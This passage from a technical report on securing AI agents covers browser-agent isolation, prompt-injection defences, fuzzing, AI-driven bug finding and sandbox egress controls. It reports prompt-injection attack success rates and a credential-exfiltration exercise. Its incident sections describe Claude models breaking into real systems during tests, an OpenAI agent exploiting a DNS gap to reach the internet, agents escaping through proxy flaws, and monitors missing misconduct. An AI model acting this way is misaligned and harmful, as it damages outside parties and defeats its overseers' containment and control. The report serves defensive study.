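In eight of the nine, the privileged side accepted instructions without checking who had sent them. A hijacked renderer could therefore send the agent instructions as if the user had typed them. The exception, WebPilot, can only read and summarise certain pages, so it offered no risky action to misuse. All nine also let a hijacked renderer read some of the agent's stored data, such as past conversations or the user's key for the model service.

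Normally, an attacker who controls one renderer in Chrome needs a second bug to reach other sites. With these agents, the attacker didn't need one, because the agents already had permission to act on every site. The agents broke the rule Reis and colleagues set for Chrome's browser process, which must never trust information a renderer provides about itself.

Much of the fix is simple because Chrome's browser process already tracks which site each renderer belongs to and attaches this information to every message. Lee and colleagues recommend that agents accept instructions only from their own control panel, block renderers from reading stored data directly, and share as little with renderers as possible.

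Their remaining recommendation, for ordinary prompt injection, is to keep web content from reaching the part of the agent that makes plans, and to add a second model that checks whether each action fits the user's request. In tests on 100 tasks without these changes, planted instructions succeeded in 89% of cases against BrowserOS and 52% against Nanobrowser, one of the extensions. With the changes, none succeeded. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 20% to 14% in BrowserOS and rose from 27% to 29% in Nanobrowser. Each attack aimed at a single action, and the researchers had adapted the attacks to the products' existing protections but not to the new checker, so a determined attacker might do better.

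### Tracking where data came from

Origin lists limit where an agent can go, but everything it reads within those limits can still influence everything it does. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks individual pieces of data instead. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places it in a family of defences that build on an idea Willison published in 2023. These defences use one model to plan actions without ever seeing untrusted text, and a second model, which can't use any tools, to read that text.

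Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to copy the amount from a supplier's web page into the accounting service. A system like CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. Using only the bookkeeper's request, the planning model writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the amount and enters it in the accounting service.
2. The second model reads the page and returns an amount. The harness stores it under a name such as "amount", with a label that records its source. The planning model can use the name but doesn't see the value.
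3. Before each action, the harness compares the labels with a policy. The policy might allow amounts from this supplier to go to the accounting service and nowhere else.

A line planted on the page could change the amount but couldn't add a step to the program, even if it fooled the second model completely. Chrome's designers cite CaMeL as a partial inspiration for a model that reviews the agent's proposed actions, but their protection is weaker because Chrome's planning model still reads web pages and the reviewer could misjudge an action.

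The approach works best when the steps don't depend on what the untrusted text contains. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to do whatever a client's e-mail requests, the planning model can't write the program without reading the e-mail.

SPIDES adapts this kind of tracking to web browsing, where one page can mix data of very different kinds. A shop's page may contain the shop's own price, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's card, all from one origin. SPIDES asks the shop to label each part of the page with its trustworthiness and its permitted readers. The harness keeps the same two labels for everything the planning model has seen. When the model sees a new item, the harness keeps only the readers permitted for both the old and the new material:

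new readers = old readers ∩ the item's readers

At first, the model has seen only public text, so any site may receive what it writes. If it looks at the card details, only the user and the shop may receive what it writes. If it then reads the stranger's review, the harness also marks everything the model has seen as untrusted. From then on, the agent needs the user's approval to type anything into another site, because the review could have prompted the action and the text could include the card details. It also needs approval to buy anything from the shop.

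Without the review, SPIDES would let the agent send the card details to another site, on the grounds that no attacker could have influenced the decision. It would protect users from attackers but not from a model's own mistakes.

Researchers disagree about whether the same-origin policy is the right rule for agents. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the policy to agents. Wang and colleagues did so with SOPGuard, which labels data by origin and asks the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. SOPGuard stopped every leak in their own tests and made the agent 2% to 6% slower.

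Zverev and colleagues argue that the policy is both too weak and too strict. A planted review could make the agent publish the user's address as another review on the same shop's site, without crossing an origin. Many useful tasks also need to cross origins, as 22 of the 56 in their tests did.

The evaluation used 28 imitation websites and 56 attacks to compare the defences. It let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text, to exclude any protection from the model's training. Under this assumption, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none against SPIDES. SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks. It asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task on average, compared with 0.22 times for SOPGuard.

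The tests assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request, so real results would be worse. SPIDES also needs website operators to label their pages correctly. The SPIDES paper compares these labels to the descriptions many sites already provide for blind users. But so many sites label even their file formats wrongly that Chrome's response filter has to inspect the files.

### Drawing a boundary around a task

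Separating data by owner works for agents when the harness can identify the owners. The accounting firm knows which client each invoice belongs to, so it can start a separate agent for each client, with its own sandbox and credentials. An agent that follows an instruction planted in one client's invoice then can't reach another client's files. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest doing the same in browsers, with a separate agent for each origin.

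The boundary is harder to draw around a task. A web address identifies the site's owner, so Chrome can choose a process with a simple rule. A request such as "pay the invoices due this week" doesn't specify which sites the agent needs. Someone has to work out that it may need the mailbox, the accounting service and the bank. If the list is too short, the task fails, and if it is too long, a planted instruction can reach more sites. A developer can write the list once for a job that repeats, such as totalling invoices. That isn't possible for a general-purpose assistant, so Chrome leaves the decision to a gating function.

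The agent also mixes data from different sources. In Chrome, the process that shows the recipe never holds the bank's page. A model that compares two contracts needs both in its prompt, so it holds them together, as the old shared renderer held pages from different sites. Moving the model to another process or machine doesn't separate them.

Splitting the work between two agents can help when only a small result, such as an amount, has to pass between them. Such a split isn't possible with the two contracts, so the harness has to restrict what the agent can do after reading them.

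An agent's memory can also mix data from different tasks. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it listed seven, drawing on earlier conversations and pages. False information from a hostile page could persist in the same way. Chrome's engineers had to divide even the "back" button's history by site, because it can contain half-completed forms. The accounting firm would similarly have to give its agents a separate memory for each client.

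## Fuzzing, AI bug finding and the speed of repair

A separate memory for each client keeps data apart only if the program that enforces the separation works correctly. Sandboxes, validators and origin checks also have to work correctly, so browser makers test theirs constantly. Their standard method is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. In 2026, they also began using AI models on a large scale to search the source code for faults. Agent developers can test their sandboxes in both ways if they can tell when a test has failed, which is easy when a program crashes but much harder when an agent misuses something it is allowed to do.

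### Generating programs that reach the compiler

Random text is a poor test of a JavaScript engine because the engine's parser rejects almost all of it. Even a grammatically correct program may throw an exception, for example by calling a function that doesn't exist, and stop before it has run any function often enough for the engine to compile it.

Older fuzzers got around this by wrapping each statement in a try-catch block, which lets a program continue after an exception. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) explain in *FUZZILLI* that these blocks hide compiler bugs because they add paths through the program, which prevent many of the compiler's optimisations. When the researchers added such blocks to programs that had exposed bugs, most of those programs stopped exposing them.

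Fuzzilli, a JavaScript fuzzer, generates programs that usually run without exceptions. It writes each program in an intermediate language, as a list of simple instructions that take variables as inputs and store any result in a new variable. For example, "x + 42" takes two instructions, one to load 42 into a variable and one to add it to x. Every program must define its variables before using them and close every loop it opens, so it always translates into syntactically valid JavaScript.

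Fuzzilli can change a program by giving an instruction a different input, altering an operation or constant, copying in part of another program, or inserting new code. Edits to JavaScript text often make no difference to the compiler. For example, a program that stores 42 in a variable and then adds it to x calculates the same thing as "x + 42". Changes in the intermediate language are more likely to affect the calculation.

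The fuzzer repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a program from its collection, which at first contains a single one-line program, and makes a random change.
2. It translates the result into JavaScript and runs it in a version of the engine that records which parts of the engine's own code are in use.
3. If the engine crashes, Fuzzilli saves the program for a person to examine.
4. If the program finishes normally and reaches engine code that no earlier program reached, Fuzzilli removes any unnecessary instructions and adds the program to the collection.

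The last step lets complicated programs develop from simple ones. Fuzzilli also tracks each variable's likely type, so its programs rarely call a number as if it were a function. Between 50% and 75% of them run without an exception.

Groß and colleagues made the engines compile functions after about 100 runs, to save time, and turned on assertions, which are checks that engineers write into an engine during development and leave out of the released version because they slow it down. In one case, a failed assertion revealed that Safari's compiler wrongly assumed a certain operation could never start garbage collection. An attacker could have exploited this mistake with a carefully timed program. A fuzzer would be unlikely to produce such a program by chance, but the assertion exposed the mistake without it.

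In six months on about 500 processor cores, Fuzzilli found 17 exploitable vulnerabilities, eight of them in Safari's engine, five in Firefox's and four in Chrome's. All 17 involved JIT compilation. On average, they were at least 16 months old, even though the browser makers had been fuzzing these engines themselves. In separate 24-hour runs, Fuzzilli covered only 53% to 59% of the branches in the compilers' code, which are the points where execution can take different paths.

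### When a wrong answer looks normal

In testing, an oracle is the mechanism that decides whether a run has failed. Fuzzilli's oracle detects crashes, including those caused by failed assertions. Engine developers also use sanitizers, which add checks for invalid memory accesses, but these checks cover the engine's C++ code and not the machine code that the JIT compiler produces.

A compiler bug may trigger none of these. *Jit-Picking* (Bernhard, Scharnowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let the absolute-value function in Safari's engine return a negative number. A short program could trigger it and finish normally with the wrong result. Corrupting memory required additional code in which the compiler removed a bounds check because it assumed the result was positive. Fuzzers could already generate the short program, but they could not detect that it had exposed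 a bug.

The researchers' tool, JIT-Picker, checks a JavaScript engine's JIT compiler against the same engine's interpreter. It runs each program once with the interpreter alone and once with the JIT compiler turned on. Each run produces a hash, a short number calculated from the values of the program's variables. If the two hashes differ, one of the runs is probably wrong. Comparing different browsers' engines would cause many false alarms, because the JavaScript standard lets engines differ in some details.

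Random numbers and clock readings also differ between runs, so Bernhard and colleagues made the engines return fixed values or disabled the functions involved. A harder problem was that observing a value can hide a bug. If a program prints a variable, the compiler can't discard the calculation that produced it, and may never perform a faulty optimisation. For Firefox's engine, the researchers built the observation into the compiler itself, so that it interfered much less with optimisation. This took more than 600 lines of code, but it let them check values inside loops, where some errors occur only in certain iterations.

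In ten months on one to four servers, JIT-Picker found 32 bugs that were not publicly known. In a three-day test, the extra runs reduced the number of programs it could try by only 13%. Mozilla paid the researchers a $10,000 reward.

Some of the 32 bugs were not security flaws when they were found. One made a text-search function in Safari's engine return a number when it should return only an object or an empty value. WebKit's developers considered it harmless because none of their optimisations relied on the type of that result. V8 has optimisations that do, and attackers have exploited similar mistakes there. A wrong result that is harmless today can become a vulnerability when someone adds an optimisation that relies on it.

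*FuzzJIT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also improved the oracle and found 33 new bugs in four engines in one month, including three shown to be exploitable. Comparing an interpreter with a compiler still misses any mistake that both share.

### Giving the tester a broken engine

The V8 Sandbox needs another kind of oracle, because memory corruption inside it doesn't count as a failure. According to V8's 2024 announcement, testing a security boundary requires a clear description of the attacker, a way to imitate that attacker and, ideally, an automatic way to detect failure. V8's threat model describes the attacker, and a special build lets testers imitate one by giving them control of the memory inside the sandbox. To detect failures automatically, V8 checks whether a crash violated the sandbox's guarantees.

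According to V8's developer notes, the check also reports reads outside the sandbox, although the sandbox is only meant to prevent writes. Filtering out the reads would be difficult, and sometimes the same flaw also allows a write. Bars and colleagues found 19 bugs in the V8 Sandbox with a tool that altered data as V8 read it. They let the program continue after an out-of-bounds read, and in at least two cases this revealed a harmful write shortly afterwards.

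To find bugs efficiently, a testing tool with the attacker's powers also needs feedback about newly reached code and must start altering data at the right time. When Bars and colleagues turned off the feedback, their tool found no security bugs in runs of the same length. It also found none when it began altering data while V8 was still starting up. V8 reads from the sandbox almost 194,000 times before it reaches the first line of a script, so the tool tended to get stuck there. A real attacker has no control during startup.

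The tool also found a type of bug that seems to have been unknown. V8 stores some choices in the sandbox as numbers, such as 0, 1 or 2, and code outside the sandbox did not handle any other number. An attacker could write a different number there and make that code behave unpredictably. After the reports, V8's developers opened a general task to harden code of this kind.

### Mozilla's search with Claude Mythos Preview

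Fuzzers try huge numbers of inputs without understanding the code they test. An AI model can read the code, guess where it might fail and write a test to check. Mozilla's early experiments with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false reports to be practical, because the models only read the code. After Anthropic reported several Firefox bugs in February 2026, Mozilla built a harness that also lets a model run its tests.

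The harness tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and write a test that demonstrates it. The model can run the test, study the result and try again. Mozilla runs many of these searches in parallel in temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. It started with Claude Opus 4.6 and later switched to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

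Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox releases in April 2026 fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. They came from the following sources:

| How Mozilla learned of the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
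| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. An attacker would also have to combine most of these bugs with others to get past Firefox's other defences.

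Mozilla published details of 12 bugs that the model found. One was in the JIT compiler, where a wrong comparison could make the compiler skip initialising a WebAssembly object that was still in use. Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed this code extensively. Another bug affected extremely long tables, and fuzzers had missed it for years. Two more were 15 and 20 years old. The model also found an incomplete check in the sandbox that Firefox uses for third-party libraries.

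Several of the 12 bugs could help an attacker escape from the renderer process. When Mozilla searches for such bugs, it lets the model modify the code that runs inside the renderer, to imitate an attacker who has already taken over that process. V8's special build serves the same purpose.

Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes (shared objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit properties) in the browser's privileged main process. Mozilla froze these prototypes so that scripts can't change them, rather than fixing each case separately. The harness's logs show that the model tried many times to alter prototypes and that the freeze stopped it. A design change like this can block a whole type of attack, even by models that didn't exist when it was made.

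Mozilla's figures don't show that AI models find more bugs than fuzzers for the same effort, because Mozilla put an unusual amount of work into this search and earlier fuzzing had already removed many of the bugs that fuzzers find easily. The two methods also work together. Mozilla built the harness on its fuzzing systems, and the high ratings rely on the same kind of sanitizer reports that fuzzers use.

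### From a report to a fix

More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Heise doubts that developers will check and repair all other software as quickly (*As many Firefox vulnerabilities closed in April*).

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's strongest models to find flaws in important software, shows how repair can lag behind discovery. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public list contained 5,276 flaws as of 2 November, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Of these, 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed, 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers but not yet marked as fixed, and 193 were waiting to be reported. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind the article, adds that Anthropic's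 total findings grew by 11,813 in two months while the number of fixes grew by 15.

The list probably understates how much developers have repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the list covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself, and leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. The 271 fixes in Firefox 150 alone exceed the list's total. VulnCheck has counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the list marks as fixed.

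Checking the reports is still slow. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Its new service scans open-source projects on request and leaves more of the checking to their maintainers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess.

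AI models can also write fixes, but they seem less reliable at this than at finding bugs. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws under various conditions. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit a flaw without introducing other errors. Some passed the available tests but did not fix the underlying cause. Newer models may do better, but an experienced engineer should still review the patches.

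Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) says that Chrome's engineers use AI to find, sort and fix bugs, and have also sped up Chrome's updates.

### Paying for bug reports

Browser makers also pay bounties to outsiders who report bugs. AI has made reports, including bad ones, much easier to produce. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting one category of reports to its open-source bounty programme because it was receiving too many automated submissions, often invalid ones, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

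Google cut its Chrome bounties in May, then raised some of them in October. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that the basic reward for memory corruption quadrupled to $2,000, with much larger payments for high-impact bugs. This may encourage researchers to prove that a bug is serious instead of submitting many weak reports.

Google also paid XBOW a record $250,000 for a complete Chrome exploit, which XBOW's researchers built with an OpenAI model in six days (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). At least in expert hands, AI can now help with a full attack as well as find individual bugs.

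### From a fix to an installed update

A fix protects people only after they install it. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is published and when people install it. The source code of V8 and Firefox is public, so an attacker can study a change, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who haven't updated. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect these people, but it can't hide the changed code. AI models probably make the patch gap more dangerous, because they can help attackers understand a change faster.

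Attackers sometimes know about a flaw before a fix exists, as with the V8 flaw that Google patched on 3 September. Constantin notes that a reporting deadline under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect eight days later. Manufacturers now have 24 hours to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, but users may still have to wait longer for a fix.

Cloudflare can close the patch gap faster than a browser maker because it controls the servers that run its customers' scripts. Varda and colleagues report that its systems install V8 security fixes within hours, sooner than Chrome does. Chrome also updates automatically, but the update has to reach billions of devices, and users may not restart the browser for days.

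V8 is also part of many other products. Bars and colleagues mention Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser; Electron, which developers use to build desktop applications; and Cloudflare's workerd. When V8's engineers fix a flaw, the developers of each product must adopt the new version and release an update. Developers of applications built with Electron must then ship the new Electron version.

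A company that runs AI-written scripts in its own copy of workerd has to install for itself the V8 fixes that Cloudflare installs for its customers. If it updates once a month, a hostile script may be able to exploit a publicly known flaw for several weeks. Before choosing an isolate, an agent's developer should find out who will update the engine and how quickly.

### What counts as a failed agent test

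When developers run hostile scripts in an agent's sandbox, failure is easy to define. If a script opens a forbidden file or network connection, the sandbox has a bug. Developers can usually fix it with an ordinary code change and keep the script to check that the bug doesn't return.

The harness code that reads the sandbox's output needs testing too. A developer could follow Bars and colleagues by altering the data just before the harness reads it, for example by replacing a number with text or misstating a file's length. The harness should reject the altered data without crashing or doing anything outside its permissions.

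Misuse of a permitted action is harder to detect. If a planted line makes the invoice agent leave out a supplier, nothing crashes, so the test needs a stated policy to check against. The policy might require the recorded amount to equal the sum of all forty invoices.

A tester can give the agent a folder of invoices with a known total and check its answer against that total. Without a known total, the tester could use the JIT-Picker method, running the agent on the same invoices with and without the planted line and checking that the two totals match. The model may write a different script each time, but both scripts should calculate the same sum. If the agent instead writes a reply to a client, two acceptable replies may be worded differently, so a simple comparison would cause many false alarms.

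Google tests Chrome's agent with hostile websites. Parker says security researchers wrote the first attacks and language models generate variations on them. The tests concentrate on social media posts and advertisements, which can reach many people, and on lasting harm such as unauthorized payments or stolen passwords. Google tracks the share of attacks that succeed and uses it to judge changes to the agent. It also offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious breaches of the agent's security boundaries.

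A low attack success rate gives less assurance than a fixed bug. Once an engineer adds a missing bounds check, the input that exploited it fails every time, but if Google trains a model to ignore one planted instruction, the model may still follow a differently worded one.

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by enforcing part of the policy in ordinary code. If the harness limits a payment to the amount on an approved invoice, testers can check that limit without having to predict whether the model will obey it. A request such as "deal with my mail" is harder to turn into exact rules, so its tests will still depend partly on people's or models' judgement.

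### When the code's author can find engine bugs

V8 isolates are safer if few attackers can find and exploit new V8 bugs. Doing so has required expert skill, but the results from Mozilla and XBOW suggest that AI models increasingly have part of that skill. A model that writes scripts for a JavaScript sandbox may therefore be able to find a flaw in the engine that contains them.

Previously, an attacker who used a planted instruction to escape an isolate had to supply a working exploit. If the model is capable enough, the attacker may now only need to persuade it to look for one. The model might also look for a way out on its own if the sandbox prevents it from completing its task.

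Neither result shows that an agent could do this during an ordinary job. Mozilla gave its models the source code, many virtual machines and explicit instructions to find bugs, and XBOW's researchers worked with their model for six days. An invoice agent needs only a few short scripts. But V8's source code is public, so a model may already know much of it from training. An agent that runs for days can also try many scripts, using each result to write the next.

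The harness can make such a search easier to notice. Scripts that add up invoices should almost never crash the engine, so the harness could stop the task after the first engine crash and save the script for investigation. It should not return the crash details to the model, because they would help with the next attempt. Limiting the number of scripts would also help, but it would hinder a coding agent that needs many test runs.

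These measures might miss an exploit that works the first time, so developers should not rely on V8 bugs being rare. Running the engine inside a virtual machine, as Cloudflare advises for workerd, becomes more important because an attacker then also needs a bug in different software. AI models may get better at finding those bugs too, but needing both still makes an attack harder. A company that runs its own isolates would probably benefit more from adding the virtual machine and installing V8 fixes within hours than from trying to predict which models can break the engine.

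## Harm done within granted permissions

A virtual machine and an up-to-date engine can work as designed and still not prevent damage that a script has permission to do. Suppose the bookkeeper's sandbox allows network access, and the line planted in an invoice leads the model to write a script that uploads all forty invoices to a stranger's server. The script never corrupts memory, so the V8 Sandbox has nothing to contain. A validator like Mohabi's would find every guard in place. The hypervisor lets the upload through because its settings allow network traffic.

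### Why browsers have less of this problem

Scripts on a web page can also send data to the page's author at any time. Browsers can allow this because a page has very little worth sending unless it first exploits a bug to reach the user's files or other sites' data.

Unlike a browser's sandbox, an agent's sandbox has the valuable data inside from the start, so it has to withhold network access instead. A bookkeeper, for example, uses an agent because it can read the invoices. The nearest equivalent in a browser is a file that the user uploads to a website. Once the user has chosen the file, the browser can't control what the site does with it.

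Agents are also getting more permissions. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service. By then, its developers routinely granted that much access because it made Claude more useful.

### Open connections and reckless models

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, so they could reach the internet without escaping from the test environment.

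Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first account of these events, treated them mainly as operational failures. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests had noticed the open connection. Checking every network route beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped. The prompts also didn't limit where the model could look for the hidden text.

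The September assessment puts more weight on the models' conduct. Anthropic's researchers restarted the recorded runs from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous, and clearer signs short of that made little difference, so a mistaken belief doesn't fully explain what it did. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a clearer prompt might have prevented some of the harm.

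According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model still took unauthorised actions. As in Anthropic's own tests, the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have.

Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report on a different failure, on 20 September. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot.

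| Incident | Error in the setup | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four tests | An internet connection that nobody had intended | Broke into real systems, in some cases despite signs that they were real |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | None reported; the testers granted internet access deliberately | Took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
| OpenAI's training run | A gap in DNS filtering | Found the gap and used it |

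OpenAI stopped the run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it tightened its controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out the rules that followed, under which frontier training has no live internet access and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that such tests found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate.

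Setup errors are easier to fix than a model's conduct because an engineer can check whether a connection works before the model starts. Anthropic built an imitation of the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. An operator still can't rely on a model that attacks outsiders that often, even if the imitation exaggerates the real risk.

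### No network by default

The totalling script needs no network connection, so the simplest control is to run it without one. This stops the upload whether an attacker planted the idea or the model came up with it. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

The rule has to be in force when the script runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting makes this a hard failure instead. A company that depends on the sandbox should turn that setting on, since nobody may be watching for the warning.

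The OpenAI incident shows that supporting services such as DNS also count as network access. A good test covers every route out of the sandbox, including DNS lookups, before the agent gets any data.

Cutting the script's network connection doesn't prevent local harm. It could still delete invoices, report a false total or leave a file that another program later runs with network access.

### Approved destinations

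Many tasks need some network access, so developers put a proxy between the sandbox and the internet to control egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox. In Claude Code it works roughly like this:

1. A command in the sandbox asks to connect to a host. The only way out is through the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
2. The proxy compares the host's name with an allowlist, a list of approved destinations.
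3. If the name is on the list, the proxy makes the connection. If not, it blocks the request or asks the user, depending on the settings.

The standard proxy relies on the hostname the command supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code can sometimes exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect all the traffic, but that proxy then handles every secret in it and becomes a more valuable target.

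Even a perfect check of the destination does not stop data from leaving through an allowed destination. Files left Cowork's sandbox this way, through an Anthropic file service. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because approving a host approves everything that anyone can do there. A second proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that machine, so an attacker's own access key no longer works.

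For the same reason, the proxy for the bookkeeper's accounting service has to restrict operations as well as destinations. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a proxy for Git in the web version of Claude Code. That proxy checks, for instance, that the agent saves changes only to the branch (the line of development) set for the session. Writing such narrow rules for each service takes work, so they make the most sense for the few services an agent uses constantly.

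The proxy is also software that hostile code can attack. Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that in an earlier OpenAI incident, agents got out through flaws in the one proxy they had permission to use, and that staff had seen a warning sign weeks before they acted.

### Access for one task

Least access means giving a task only the rights it needs and removing them afterwards. The harness can split the bookkeeper's job into two steps. First, a script with no network connection reads the forty invoices and returns a number. Then a second script receives the number and permission to enter it in the accounting service, but not the invoices. Neither script has both the invoices and a way to send them out.

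An agent's rights are hard to keep small over time. When a Claude Code user approves a new host, they can allow it once or permanently, and permanent approval is less trouble. Claude Code also combines the lists of folders that commands may write to from different settings files, so a project can add to what the user or an administrator has allowed. After a few months, an agent may have the rights for every task it has ever done. Starting each task from a fixed template would prevent this, but users would have to approve some things again.

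A connected tool can also change while its permissions stay the same. Anthropic points out that a developer can read a locally installed tool's code and pin the version, but the operator of a remote service can change its behaviour after the user approves it.

An agent that has only the permissions its task needs can still do harm with them. An agent that tidies a bookkeeper's invoice folder has to be able to move files, so it can also move the wrong ones. The bookkeeper's best protection against this is a backup that the agent can't access.

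### What approval prompts can catch

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before each write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic, like NVIDIA, concluded that the more prompts users see, the less attention they pay to each one. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine.

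Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox and let commands run inside it without asking the user, which cut prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are more informative, since many concern something outside the sandbox's limits. Anthropic hasn't published figures on whether users judge these prompts more carefully.

Experienced users approve an agent's actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This approach depends on noticing when the agent goes wrong, which gets harder as commands grow longer and more agents work at once.

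Approval fails if the attacker has fooled the approver. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The request came from the user, so nothing marked it as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

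A model can also approve commands. Claude Code's auto mode uses one that blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

### Stopping an agent in time

A halt mechanism limits the damage once a person or monitoring program notices that an agent is misbehaving. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted in August. Monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run.

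The September incident tested this arrangement. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the access after 15 minutes, well within the limit, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's November rules include a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Because a halt mechanism isn't used in normal operation, it needs regular tests under realistic conditions.

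A halt that takes thirty-five seconds could have prevented much of the damage in Anthropic's four incidents, where the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. It would be much too slow to stop a script from uploading forty invoices, which could take only a second or two.

The order to halt also depends on someone detecting the behaviour. Anthropic didn't discover one of its January 2026 incidents until August. When it later tested its monitors on the recorded incidents, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the systems as simulated, based on that reasoning. A monitor that compares network traffic with the task's permissions would avoid this problem because it doesn't need the model's explanation.

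### If most AI-written code is harmless

Most scripts that agents write do what the user asked and harm nobody. One objection to strict limits is therefore that they can break builds, interrupt people and take engineers' time to prevent harm that rarely happens. A search by Anthropic gives this objection some support. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no cases of similar severity beyond the four it knew about. But many of the scanned transcripts came from runs without internet access, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for agents with real accounts and files.

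The objection is strongest against controls that evaluate every action. Suppose one command in 10,000 is overeager, and auto mode's published error rates apply. Out of a million commands, 100 are overeager, and auto mode stops 83 of them. It also blocks about 4,000 harmless commands, or about 48 for every overeager one it stops. The ratio gets worse if overeager commands are rarer.

A limit on what the script can reach doesn't have this problem if the task never needed the access. To take invented but plausible figures, suppose one script in 100,000 would leak a client's invoices and each leak costs $20,000. The expected loss is 20 cents per script:

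$20,000 ÷ 100,000 = $0.20

Turning off the network for the totalling script prevents nearly all of this loss and costs almost nothing. An approval prompt that takes ten seconds of a bookkeeper's time at $36 an hour costs 10 cents per script. It pays for itself only if the bookkeeper catches at least half of the bad scripts, which seems unlikely for someone who can't read Python.

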